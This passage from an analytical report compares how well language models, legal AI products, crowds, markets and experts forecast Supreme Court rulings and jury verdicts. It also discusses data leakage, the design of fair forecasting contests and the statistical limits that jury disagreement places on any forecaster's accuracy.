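|---|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | about 68% | 86% | 10 points or more |
| Jackson | about 71% | 86% | 10 points or more |
| Roberts | about 73% | 77% | modest |
| Kavanaugh | about 74% | 74% | little or none |
| Kagan | about 65% | 71% | modest |
| Gorsuch | about 55% | 70% | 10 points or more |
| Thomas | about 59% | 70% | little or none |
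| Barrett | about 66% | 70% | little or none |
| Alito | about 56% | 67% | little or none |

The model added most for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and almost nothing for Roberts and Kavanaugh, who are often in the majority in close cases. With about 56 votes per justice, many of these differences could be due to chance. Stiglitz found that Sotomayor's votes were significantly easier to predict than Alito's, Thomas's or Barrett's, but not than Kagan's.

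Sotomayor and Jackson fit the common theory that the most ideological justices should be the most predictable, but Alito and Thomas do not. Stiglitz suggests that the liberal minority has little control over which cases the Court takes, and that many contested cases divide the conservatives. In *NRC v. Texas*, for example, Kavanaugh wrote for a majority that threw out a challenge to a federal agency on procedural grounds, while Alito and Thomas would have decided against the agency.

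The model was also wrong about how Alito and Thomas weigh their politics against their reading of a statute. In *Thompson v. United States*, it predicted that they would uphold a conviction for making false statements, in keeping with their usual lack of sympathy for criminal defendants. They voted to reverse because the statute covers false statements but not misleading ones. In a case on a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, it predicted that the two would side with the websites, as conservatives often have in recent free-speech cases, but they voted for Texas.

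Sotomayor has taken AI forecasts as a criticism of the Court. "It shows we're way too predictable," she told a law school audience in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. She worried that the justices were not open enough to new ideas. In Stiglitz's test, she and Jackson were the two easiest justices to predict.

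### Which cases were hard

Judicial power, where the 2002 trees did so badly, was one of the model's best subjects. It got 11 of 12 such cases right, which fits the claim that these technical disputes depend on legal detail that simple models leave out. It also got all 8 civil rights cases right. Its precision and recall figures show that it forecast reversal in all 16 economic cases and was right in 12. In criminal procedure it got 6 of 10 right, the same as always predicting reversal. Stiglitz suggests that criminal cases may be harder partly because defendants facing prison will press weak or novel claims that a company would drop.

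A bitterly disputed case can be easy to forecast if it is clear in advance which side each justice will take. The model picked the winner in eight of the nine cases that the Court decided 6–3, mostly along familiar ideological lines, but in only six of the ten that it decided 7–2. The FantasySCOTUS players got half of the 7–2 cases right. The model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court releases many of its most controversial rulings, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May.

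The model did worst on technical cases that ended in an affirmance. Stiglitz lists five unanimous affirmances that it got wrong, including the ruling that upheld the law against TikTok. (His breakdown by vote margin implies only three errors in 23 unanimous cases, so one of the two counts must be wrong.) He thinks the model falls back on the base rate, which favors reversal, when it finds only a weak signal in a case. That is sensible, but it makes the model's forecasts of reversal much less useful to a lawyer than its forecasts of affirmance.

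### What oral argument added

To measure the value of oral argument, Stiglitz removed it from the summaries and retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The retrained model correctly predicted three of the fifteen affirmances, down from seven. It got 40 cases right, one fewer than always predicting reversal would have.

In this term, the briefs and the lower court's opinion improved the model's forecasts of votes but not of winners, which weakens the claim that a model gains by reading the file. The model's lead in forecasting winners came from what the justices said in court. A lawyer who wanted a forecast before argument, when there was still time to change the brief or settle, would have done no better with the model than with the base rate. One term is a small test, though, and the written documents might help with a different set of cases.

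Roberts had studied the same question shortly after he joined the Court. In a sample of 28 cases, the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time. Stiglitz points out that this figure does not measure how much oral argument adds to what a good forecaster already knew. He compared a model's predictions with and without the transcripts and found that the gain depends on the justice. The model correctly predicted Gorsuch's votes about 55% of the time without the transcripts, no better than assuming he always reverses, and 70% of the time with them. For Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh, the transcripts made almost no difference, perhaps because these justices reveal less in their questions. Argument also helped more in criminal procedure and free-speech cases than in economic or civil rights cases.

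### Asking a model without training it

Most lawyers will upload the case documents to a commercial model and ask how the Court will rule, rather than fine-tune a model themselves. Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested this approach in *Predicting the Court* on every case argued in the 2025 term, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. All four models came out before the term began, so they could not have learned the rulings in training.

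The models were surprisingly accurate on some points, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from relying on how the justices usually line up. They also forecast too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

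Vote accuracy can hide the mistake of forecasting an ideological split where there is none. Suppose the Court reverses 9–0 and a model forecasts a 6–3 reversal along ideological lines. The model has the right winner and six of the nine votes, but a lawyer who relied on it might write a brief for the six conservatives and neglect an argument that would have persuaded all nine justices.

A smaller test found the same bias. Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, gave a popular AI model the briefs from every case in the 2024 term. It predicted unanimous decisions in 21% of cases and 6–3 votes in 42%, but 42% of the decisions were unanimous and 15% were 6–3, as Isgur reports in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. She blames press coverage, which models learn from and which has become much more likely to describe the Court in partisan terms. She concludes that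 language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting outcomes, but her figures show only that the model was bad at predicting margins, and she does not say how often it picked the winner.

Fine-tuning on thousands of past votes may correct some of this, because it exposes a model to how often the justices agree, which a reader of news reports could easily miss. Stiglitz's model is also biased, but toward reversal, which matches the Court's actual tendency.

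The best case-level scores for prompted models come from *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?*, a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues that tested several models on the 2023 term. According to Stiglitz, they predicted 76% to 82% of cases correctly, slightly below the human crowd that year, and the best of them roughly matched his own model's score on the following term. But the Court finished the 2023 term in mid-2024, and many models in use by 2026 were trained on text written after that. Some of the correct predictions may therefore reflect outcomes in the training data, unless the researchers ruled that out.

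A forecast published before the ruling cannot draw on the outcome. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) published forecasts for *Chatrie*, the geofence case, after the argument and before the ruling. Three legal AI products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, received the same briefs, court records and argument transcript, and were asked to decide the case as the justices would. All three forecast a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2, although fourteen of the fifteen appeals judges had voted the other way.

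The Court ruled 6–3 for Chatrie. The products had picked the right side and reporters had not, though no product predicted the vote count. The products also expected the Court to require more supervision by judges at the later stages of such a warrant, but the justices left the warrant's validity to the lower courts. The paper reports one run of each product on one case and says that this cannot establish reliability. The always-reverse rule would also have picked the right side.

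### Forecasts without published scores

The best-known forecaster of this kind is probably SCOTUSbot, which *The Economist* began using in the summer of 2025. It builds a "digital twin" of each justice from that justice's votes, speeches and writings, and uses the nine twins to predict the outcome of a case. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) describes two earlier versions as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings but gives no figures. In that article, from May 2026, the bot forecast that President Trump would lose *Trump v. Barbara*, on birthright citizenship, by 8–1. He did lose, but this was not a hard test, because according to Feldman, a *Washington Post* analysis had rated the administration's chances as extremely low before the argument.

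Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with the bot on several of the term's biggest cases. It closed on July 1, 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the public's forecasts with the bot's. One would be valuable because people and models forecast the same cases before anyone knew the result. But it would cover only headline cases, which differ from the technical ones that were hardest for Stiglitz's model.

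Stiglitz has also been posting live forecasts for the 2025 term on his research log. His article appeared before the term ended and does not score them, and no later score seems to be public. Until one is published, the evidence for his model comes from a single term that had ended before he tested it.

Newer models have since overtaken all those used in these tests. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized ones. Scores from 2024 and 2025 models may therefore understate how well current models could forecast court decisions.

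### Simulated jurors

Since there are no jury votes to train on, some lawyers ask a language model to play the jurors, as a cheap substitute for a mock trial with paid volunteers. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a test of such simulations.

It contains 500 invented criminal cases, which a language model wrote and a practicing lawyer checked, sending 67 back to be rewritten. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, and each defendant makes a courtroom statement of about fifteen sentences. Wu also created twelve jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Twenty language models played all twelve jurors, with and without the defendant's statement, and produced more than 400,000 decisions. In each one, the model chose "not guilty" or a charge from a list, and Wu converted the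 choice to a severity score from 0 to 15.

Several of the results resemble findings about real jurors. In most models, the statement left 70% to 80% of decisions unchanged, and research on people also suggests that most jurors make up their minds early. When decisions changed, they became harsher on average in 15 of the 20 models, often because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission of guilt. Conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. Jurors were also more lenient toward defendants whose background suited their politics, and that match had a stronger effect than emotion or remorse in the statement.

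Wu also had twelve Americans without legal training judge 25 of the cases before and after reading the defendant's statement. They left their decision unchanged 70% of the time, made it milder 13% of the time and harsher 17%. On average, severity rose by 0.29 points. In the same cases, the models' average changes ranged from a fall of 0.50 with Gemini 3 Flash to a rise of 0.92 with Qwen3. A lawyer deciding whether a client should speak could therefore get opposite advice from two models.

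The check did not cover the strongest result, the effect of background, because nearly all the participants were political moderates and Wu dropped that factor from the analysis of their answers. The instructions also told the models that a juror's "role background may affect your decision", which encourages the bias the study measured. And because the models have presumably read about biased juries, they may be repeating what people believe about jurors.

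Even an accurate simulation of twelve separate jurors would not be enough to forecast a verdict. A federal criminal jury must be unanimous, and its members usually disagree at first. In JuryBench, the most common decision in a case accounted for 64.5% of all decisions on average, across models, jurors and versions of the defendant. If twelve jurors each had that chance of choosing it and never talked, all twelve would choose it in about one trial in 200. Most real juries do reach a verdict, so discussion must change many votes, and a forecaster needs to know in which direction. A simulation that stops before the discussion cannot test the simple assumption that the initial majority wins. Wu left out deliberation to isolate the effect of the defendant's statement.

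Letting simulated jurors talk to one another may not be enough to make them argue, give way and hold out as people do when someone's freedom is at stake. In the fall of 2025, Joseph Kennedy, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, staged a trial in which AI jurors debated the case. Another professor there, Eisha Jain, said they seemed to be "debating something casual", like whether to order coffee or tea, according to a Reuters report quoted by SCOTUSblog. That is one person's impression of one event.

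The cases in JuryBench also never went to trial, so nobody can work out how often the simulated jurors would have been right or whether their probabilities were calibrated. Murthy and colleagues could at least score their juror models against the decisions of 137 real people. To do the same for whole juries, researchers would have to simulate actual trials, including the jury's deliberations, and publish the forecasts before the verdicts.

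## Who forecasts best when conditions are equal

Stiglitz's language model predicted 82% of Supreme Court cases correctly, the FantasySCOTUS crowd 76%, the 2002 decision trees 75% and the 2002 legal experts 59%. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from two terms 22 years apart, and the forecasters had to make their predictions at different stages of a case.

Most of the other records also concern the Supreme Court, which decides a tiny share of all lawsuits. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on ordinary lawsuits in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*. They took a random sample of 102,721 lawsuits from 1996 to 2022 in the federal and state courts of 12 states, trained a model on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest. At each new filing, the model estimates the probabilities of a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement. It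 uses the documents filed so far, the results of similar earlier cases, and the past records of the judge and the law firms.

| Forecaster | Court and years | Moment of forecast | Cases | Accuracy | Simple rule | Calibration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial lawyers, own cases | US trial courts, study of 2010 | 6 to 12 months before trial | 481 | about 57% | 57% | Yes |
| Legal experts | Supreme Court, 2002 term | Before argument | 68 | 59% (66% by majority) | Not given | No |
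| Classification trees | Supreme Court, 2002 term | Before argument | 68 | 75% | Not given | No |
| Random forest of Katz and colleagues | Supreme Court, 1816–2015 | Up to the ruling | about 28,000 | 70% | 68% | No |
| Boosted trees with transcripts | Supreme Court, 2005–2015 | After argument | about ten terms | 74% | 68% | No |
| FantasySCOTUS, selected players | Supreme Court, 2011–2016 terms | Up to the ruling | 425 | about 74% (best rule 81%) | 65% | No |
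| FantasySCOTUS, whole crowd | Supreme Court, 2024 term | Up to the ruling | 55 | 76% | 73% | No |
| Stiglitz's language model | Supreme Court, 2024 term | End of argument | 56 | 82% | 73% | Yes |
| Betting markets | Two Supreme Court cases, one jury trial | Days to months before the ruling | 3 | 2 of 3 | None | Not for courts |
| Model of Lera and colleagues | Civil courts in 12 states | At every filing | 20,545 | 61% | about 44% | In part |

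The "simple rule" column gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome, or the nearest equivalent the researchers tested. The lawyers' accuracy is estimated from their success rates at each confidence level, counting forecasts of about 50% as half right.

### The base rate

The language model predicted 82% of cases correctly, 9 points more than the always-reverse rule. The selected crowds of 2011–2016 predicted only about 74% correctly, but they beat the rule by 9.5 points on average. The Court reversed less often in those years, so the rule was less accurate.

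In the 2024 term the simple rule made 15 mistakes and the language model made 10, a third fewer. The typical selected crowd made about 27% fewer mistakes than the rule, the boosted trees 19% fewer and the random forest 8% fewer. The whole FantasySCOTUS crowd made 13 mistakes in its 55 cases, where the rule would have made 14 or 15. The trial lawyers made no fewer mistakes than the rule.

Stiglitz reran the older models on the same cases from the 2024 term, and neither clearly beat the always-reverse rule. The 2002 model, which uses a decision tree for each justice, needs a stable bench, but the current nine justices had sat together for only two terms before 2024. Trained on those two terms, the trees got 70% of cases right. Trained on every term since 2010, but without the links between the justices' trees, they got 72%. The random forest, trained on about 80,000 votes cast since 1946, got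 73% to 75%.

The rule of always forecasting a reversal was right in 41 of the 56 cases, and it is hard to beat when reversals are so common. A forecaster can do better only by forecasting that the Court will affirm in some cases and being right in more than half of those cases.

The always-reverse rule was right on 65% of votes, so it is easier to beat on votes. Stillwell and Harrington found that much of their four models' accuracy on votes came from the justices' ordinary ideological alignment. A stricter test would therefore compare a model with a rule that assigns each justice to their usual side, but none of the vote records in the table has been tested this way.

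The base rate also provides a benchmark for probabilities. Someone who gave every case in the 2024 term a 73.2% chance of reversal would have had a squared gap of 0.268² in the 41 reversals and 0.732² in the 15 affirmances:

(41 × 0.072 + 15 × 0.536) / 56 = 0.196

For votes, 328 to reverse and 173 to affirm, the constant forecast is 65.5%:

(328 × 0.119 + 173 × 0.429) / 501 = 0.226

| Brier score, 2024 term | Reverse, 100% sure | Constant forecast at the base rate | Language model |
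|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.268 | 0.196 | 0.16 |
| Votes | 0.345 | 0.226 | 0.17 |

The model beats both benchmarks, even though the constant forecast has the unfair advantage of using the Court's 73% reversal rate, which nobody knew in advance. A forecaster who had used 63%, the average over the 35 terms up to 2015, would have scored about 0.207 on cases.

The model's lead of 0.036 over the constant forecast on cases is encouraging but uncertain, and it comes from only one term. According to Stiglitz, the model's probabilities of reversal average about 65%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With forecasts spread like that, the lead has a standard error of roughly 0.02 on 56 cases, so it is a little under two standard errors above zero.

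### A lead of two cases

The gap between the language model's 82% and the crowd's 76% is three or four cases. Each percentage has a standard error of more than 5 points, which is about the size of the gap.

The lead shrinks further when the two forecasters face the same cases. Stiglitz breaks down both records by the justices' vote margin, for 54 cases in all. His percentages imply that the model got 44 right and the crowd 42. The model got one more right among the 8–1 cases and one more among the 7–2 cases, and the two tied on the unanimous, 6–3 and 5–4 cases and the single 6–2 case.

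A lead of two cases cannot be statistically significant. The evidence would be strongest if the two forecasters had differed on only two cases and the model had been right on both. But when two equally good forecasters differ on two cases, one of them will be right on both half the time.

The crowd has a longer record. Its percentages for the 2021 to 2024 terms are consistent with 181 correct forecasts in 229 cases, or 79%, with a standard error of just under 3 points. The language model could therefore be better than the crowd, equal to it or slightly worse.

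In the 2024 term, the crowd predicted about 80% of votes correctly and Stiglitz's model about 74%. This lead of 25 to 30 votes could come from only a few cases, because a forecaster who misjudges one case can get nine votes wrong.

### The hour of the forecast

Stiglitz's tests allow a comparison of 2024-term forecasters by the latest information they could use:

| Latest information | Forecaster | Cases correct |
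|---|---|---|
| Before argument | 2002 trees, adapted | 72% |
| Before argument | Language model without transcripts | 71% |
| End of argument | Random forest, restricted | 73% |
| End of argument | Language model | 82% |
| Up to the ruling | Random forest | 75% |
| Up to the ruling | FantasySCOTUS crowd | 76% |

No forecaster in the table did better before argument than always predicting reversal. At the end of argument, only the language model did. It also got more cases right than the crowd, whose members could read months of later commentary and see which justices had already written opinions. If the crowd had stopped forecasting at the end of argument, it would probably have done no better than 76%, so comparing the two at that point would favor the model.

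The comparison is possible in principle, because FantasySCOTUS shows its running totals for each case in real time and someone could record them on the evening of each argument. Nobody seems to have published such a record.

Timing also explains part of the apparent progress in human forecasting. The experts of 2002 got 59% of their forecasts right, while recent crowds have got 75% to 83% of cases right. But the experts had to answer before oral argument, and each of their 171 forecasts was counted separately. Stiglitz attributes the better recent results to access to oral argument and late information. The 2002 classification trees had the same deadline as the experts, so the comparison between them is fair on timing.

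A few hours can make a large difference to a forecast's accuracy. In the tariff case, the market price had a Brier score of 0.16 on the morning of the argument and 0.06 after it. Someone who compared the morning price with a model's evening forecast could easily mistake the model's later information for greater skill.

Ordinary lawsuits seem to work differently. Lera and colleagues found that cases that last longer are harder to predict from the outset. After they accounted for length, their model's forecasts became no more certain as documents accumulated. A civil case has no public hearing where everyone who will decide it reveals their doubts on the same day. The finding covers only the court record, however, and a lawyer who has just questioned a witness may have learned a great deal that the record leaves out.

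### Forecasts that used the answer

Leakage can distort a forecasting record far more than a few weeks of extra time. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that in many of them, researchers "predicted" the verdict from the text of the final judgment, which contains it. Such a model might be useful for sorting old decisions, but its accuracy doesn't show how well it would forecast pending cases.

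Even researchers who remove the verdict can easily make this mistake. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against European governments and publishes judgments that begin with the history and facts of the case. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model on 584 of these judgments to predict whether the judges had found a violation, using parts of the text other than the ruling itself. The model was right 79% of the time on a sample in which half the cases were violations, and the Court's account of the facts was especially useful for prediction.

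But no lawyer can read that account while the case is pending. The judges and their staff write it as part of the judgment, so they may give more room to the facts that support their conclusion and less to the others. Aletras and colleagues used the text as a rough substitute for the documents that the parties file, but it may contain hints about the outcome that those documents lack.

In 2020 Medvedeva and two colleagues repeated the exercise for nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and predicted 75% of outcomes correctly on average. When they trained the model only on older cases and tested it on newer ones, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. That test kept later cases out of the training data, but the model's input was still the Court's own summary of the facts. A forecast made from the parties' documents before the judgment might be less accurate.

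Researchers still build models this way. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. A language model extracted each case's features from the published decision, and other models predicted the result from those features. The best model, trained on one judge's past rulings, reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.85%. Always predicting the mother would have been right in 67% of the rulings. Zambrano wanted to find out whether judges differ, and models that all use the same kind of text can help with that. But a judge who has chosen the mother will probably describe the parents in terms that support the choice, so the score doesn't show that anyone could forecast a ruling that well before it is written.

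Lera and colleagues took more care, excluding the document that records the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They also compared each case only with cases that had ended before it began. Their model scored 61%, lower than models that read judgments, but on a harder task with three possible outcomes.

Their figure has a different weakness, because court records often don't say how a case ended. The researchers counted a case as settled only if the record identified a settlement, which was true of 34% of cases. They cite an earlier estimate that about two-thirds of cases settled in two federal districts. The samples differ, but some private settlements may appear in the data as dismissals, which count as losses for the plaintiff. The model may therefore be partly predicting how the clerk will record the ending.

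With language models, leakage can be less visible, because a model may have learned the outcome of a case from news reports even if the prompt leaves out the ruling. This may have affected the 2023-term scores of Haim and colleagues and the case summaries behind Stiglitz's model. A model that can search the web while it answers could also look up an old result.

A sharp drop in a model's accuracy on cases decided after its training data ends would suggest that it had remembered the earlier outcomes rather than forecast them. With fewer than sixty cases a term, though, only a very large drop would stand out from chance.

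Hindsight can also affect results through researchers' choices, even when the data are sound. The crowd's 81% in 2011–2016 comes from the best of 277,201 ways to combine the players' predictions. Stiglitz tried a standard method for adjusting the model's probabilities but reports the unadjusted ones. That choice is fine if he based it on earlier terms, but the 2024 rulings were already public when he published, so readers have to take his word that they played no part.

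### Which comparisons hold

The 2002 contest is the closest to a completed fair test, because the model and the specialists forecast the same cases by the same deadline and their forecasts were posted in advance. Using six facts about each case, the model did at least as well as the specialists, at a court with a stable membership. Such models may no longer be useful, since the adapted trees did no better in 2024 than always predicting reversal.

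The selected crowds also beat the base rate by an average of 9.5 points over 425 cases, a lead too large to be luck. But those players could wait until the day of the ruling to forecast, and nobody tested a model against them under the same deadline.

The language model's lead over the older models at the end of argument is plausible because it had transcripts that they lacked, but that lead is based on only five cases. Its lead over the crowd is still too small to show which forecasts better. The markets have too few scored cases to be ranked.

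Nobody has compared lawyers with a model on the same lawsuits. The closest available figures are for very confident forecasts. When the model built by Lera and colleagues put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time. Among trial lawyers who put their chance of reaching their goals between 86% and 100%, 70% reached them.

Much of that difference may come from the cases. The lawyers chose disputes that looked likely to reach trial and forecast whether they would meet a goal they had set themselves. The model's sample includes many routine claims in state courts. Lera and colleagues note that the type of party may be enough to predict the result of such claims. Still, based on these figures, a lawyer who feels 90% sure should probably get a second opinion.

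### A fair contest

In a fair contest, everyone would forecast every case the Court agrees to hear in a term, because forecasters who choose their cases can skip the ones they are unsure about. The organizers would have to say beforehand how to score a dismissal, a tied vote or a partial victory, and who decides which of these has happened.

Everyone would also forecast by the same deadlines. Two would be enough, one the day before argument and one at midnight after it. A deadline just before the ruling is impractical because the Court does not announce in advance which day it will decide a case. A market's forecast would be its price at the deadline, and a crowd's would be its players' forecasts combined by a formula fixed before the term. The language models would either run without web access or be scored in a separate category.

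All entrants would state probabilities, including the lawyers and the FantasySCOTUS players, who now choose only "affirm" or "reverse". An independent party would time-stamp and store the forecasts. The organizers would compare each entrant with a baseline that always gives the average reversal rate of the past ten terms as the probability of reversal.

The *Economist*'s challenge with Good Judgment Open came fairly close to this, though only for some headline cases of the 2025 term.

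The hardest requirement to meet is that the contest run for several terms. Suppose that one forecaster is right 82% of the time in the long run and another 76%, and that exactly one of them is right in 15% of cases. A contest would need about 320 cases, almost six terms, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. It would need fewer cases if the forecasters gave probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. If the language model's Brier score really is 0.036 better than a constant forecast, about 150 cases, less than three terms, should usually be enough to show it.

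Even three terms is a long time for language models, which developers replace within months. An entrant could instead be a fixed procedure, such as "the newest model from this company, with this prompt". The result would then apply to the procedure rather than to any one model.

The federal appeals courts would provide cases much faster, and Stiglitz calls them the natural next step. But a common deadline would be harder to use there, because the circuits name their judges at different times. The D.C. Circuit names them about two months before argument and the Eighth Circuit about one month before, while the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the argument. A forecast made a week ahead could take account of the judges in the D.C. Circuit but not in the Seventh, so the organizers would have to compare forecasters within each circuit.

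A contest like this could also test combinations of forecasters. Katz and colleagues expected some blend of experts, crowds and algorithms to do best. Blending helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. In the 2024 term, the crowd and the language model had nearly the same score at every vote margin, but the published totals do not show whether they missed the same cases.

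## How often the same case would be decided the other way

Combining forecasts cancels the mistakes that forecasters do not share, but some of the error may have nothing to do with the forecasters. If a jury convicts a defendant whom twelve other people would have acquitted after watching the same trial, someone who knew every fact of the case could still have forecast the wrong verdict. On this view, a verdict depends partly on chance, meaning things nobody can know beforehand, such as whom the court calls for jury duty that week or which juror speaks first.

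The disagreement rate is how often two independent juries or judges, given the same case, would decide it differently. A higher rate lowers the prediction ceiling, which is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach. Courts rarely try a case twice, so researchers have had to estimate the disagreement rate from experiments and from judges' private opinions of cases that juries decided.

### One trial, many juries

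*Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, reports an experiment in which 69 juries watched the same murder trial. The jurors were volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties, and the trial was a filmed re-enactment of a real case. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar, hours after the man had threatened him with a razor, and claimed self-defense. Juries could acquit, or convict of first-degree murder (a planned killing), second-degree murder (malice without planning) or manslaughter (a killing in the heat of the moment). The figures below come from a review of the book, Saltzburg's *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985).

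| Verdict | All 12 must agree | 10 of 12 must agree | 8 of 12 must agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Second-degree murder | 13 | 13 | 13 | 39 |
| Manslaughter | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Not guilty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No verdict (hung jury) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Someone who knew these totals in advance would have forecast second-degree murder every time and been right for 57% of the juries. Knowing the voting rule would not have helped, because 13 of 23 juries chose second-degree murder under each rule. Two juries picked at random from the 69 would have ended differently 59% of the time. The highest possible accuracy also depends on the question asked. All 65 juries that reached a verdict convicted the man of something, so a forecaster who only had to say "guilty" or "not guilty" would have been right about every one of them.

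A poll of the jurors before they deliberated would have been a poor way to predict the verdicts. About 30% favored manslaughter, the most popular choice, and only about a quarter favored second-degree murder. A forecaster who predicted the most popular choice would have been right for 20 of the 69 juries. Saltzburg suspects that juries settle on second-degree murder as a compromise because it lies between the harsher and milder options.

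Saltzburg also thought that a reasonable jury could have returned any of the four verdicts. The real trial ended in a conviction for second-degree murder, and the performers apparently knew that, so they may have unintentionally steered the mock juries toward it. That would have made the 69 juries agree with one another more often.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* (2019) used a larger set of jurors, with 863 members of the public from Edinburgh and Glasgow forming 64 juries of 12 or 15. Each jury watched one of two filmed trials, for rape or assault, and had up to 90 minutes to deliberate. Half of the juries could choose "not proven", a second form of acquittal in Scots law, as well as "guilty" and "not guilty". Some juries had to be unanimous, while others needed only a simple majority.

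The researchers wrote the scripts to be ambiguous so that the jurors would argue, but 50 juries acquitted, seven convicted and seven reached no verdict. Pairs of juries that saw the same trial and reached verdicts disagreed about guilt about 22% of the time. Always forecasting an acquittal would have been right for 88% of the verdicts, or for 78% of the juries if hung juries count as misses.

Critics have objected that these juries convicted far less often than real ones. Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* reports that the legal organization JUSTICE called the conviction rate unrealistically low. This objection matters a great deal for changing Scottish law but less for measuring disagreement. However, real courts also hear many clearer cases, and juries would presumably disagree less often about those.

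The most even split comes from an English study that showed three reconstructed rape trials to 30 mock juries. Ten juries watched one of the trials, and five of them returned guilty verdicts and five not guilty, according to the magazine The Justice Gap. Ten juries are too few to show that juries in general would split evenly on that case. If 70% of all possible juries would have convicted, a sample of ten would still split evenly about one time in ten.

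### Twelve draws from the jury pool

Some of this spread arises before anyone in the jury room has spoken. Suppose everyone in a county's jury pool watched a trial, and 60% would vote to convict. The court then draws twelve of them at random. The chance that exactly k of the twelve favor conviction is

C(12, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from twelve. Adding up the terms, the jury starts with a majority to convict 66.5% of the time, a six–six tie 17.7% of the time and a majority to acquit 15.8% of the time. If the first majority always prevails and the ties split evenly, the jury convicts about 75% of the time. A forecaster who knew the 60% exactly would therefore predict a conviction and be wrong in one trial out of four.

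| Share of the pool that would convict | Chance that a jury of twelve convicts | Chance that two juries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 63% | 46% |
| 60% | 75% | 37% |
| 70% | 92% | 14% |
| 80% | 99% | 2% |

Chance affects the verdict a great deal when the jury pool is nearly evenly divided and very little once 80% of it leans one way. It also matters more for small juries. If 60% of the pool favors conviction, a jury of six, like those in most Florida criminal trials, would convict only 68% of the time.

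The Scottish experiment gives a rough check on the sampling part of this model. Before deliberation, 40% of jurors at the rape trial and 26% at the assault trial favored a guilty verdict. Given those shares and juries of 12 or 15 people, the model predicts that about 54 of the 64 juries would start with a majority for acquittal. The Scottish Government reports that 51 did.

The assumption that the first majority prevails was also fairly accurate. Of the 32 juries that needed only a simple majority, 30 returned the verdict that most of their members had favored at the start. Of the juries that had to be unanimous, 25 started with a majority for acquittal, and 24 of these acquitted. Six started with a majority for conviction, but only one convicted, and the other five reached no verdict.

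That difference fits earlier research. According to *A Jury of One*, mock-jury studies suggest that a minority favoring acquittal persuades the other jurors more easily than a minority favoring conviction does, and some real juries acquit even though most of their members first wanted to convict.

Even a small lean of this kind changes the forecast. In the example with the 60% pool, if every six–six split ended in an acquittal, the jury would convict 66.5% of the time instead of 75%. If juries that started seven to five for conviction also ended up acquitting, the conviction rate would fall to 44%. Acquittal would then be the best forecast, although most of the pool would convict. A forecaster who knows only what the public thinks of a case could therefore predict the less likely verdict.

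These figures apply to forecasts made before jury selection. Once the twelve jurors are seated, a forecaster who could tell how each leaned, as jury consultants try to do, could beat the 75%.

### From disagreement to a ceiling

The link between the disagreement rate and the ceiling is a matter of algebra. Take a single case, and let m be the chance that a jury decides it the more likely way, so m is at least one half. The best possible forecaster always names the more likely outcome and is right with probability m. Two independent juries disagree if one goes the likely way and the other does not, which can happen in two orders:

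d = 2m(1 − m)

Solving this for m gives

m = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

In the example with the 60% pool, m is about 0.75 and d is about 0.37.

For a whole set of cases, we know at best the average disagreement rate, and different mixtures of cases can produce the same average. If every case is equally uncertain, the formula above gives the ceiling directly. This is the highest the ceiling can be, because the curve of m against d bends downward, so cases with different values of d have a lower average m than equally uncertain cases with the same average d.

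At the other extreme, some cases are certain and the rest are coin tosses. Two juries disagree about a coin toss half the time, so the coin tosses must make up a share 2d of all the cases. The forecaster gets all the certain cases right and half of the coin tosses, which comes to 1 − 2d + d, or 1 − d. The ceiling cannot be lower than this. Because m is at least one half, 2m(1 − m) is at least 1 − m in every case, so m is at least 1 − d. Putting the two limits together,

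1 − d ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

The lowest possible average Brier score is d/2, whatever the mixture. A forecaster who states the true probability m for a case has an expected score of m(1 − m), which is half of d.

| Disagreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Best average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 22% | 78% | 87% | 0.11 |
| 25% | 75% | 85% | 0.125 |
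| 37% | 63% | 75% | 0.185 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

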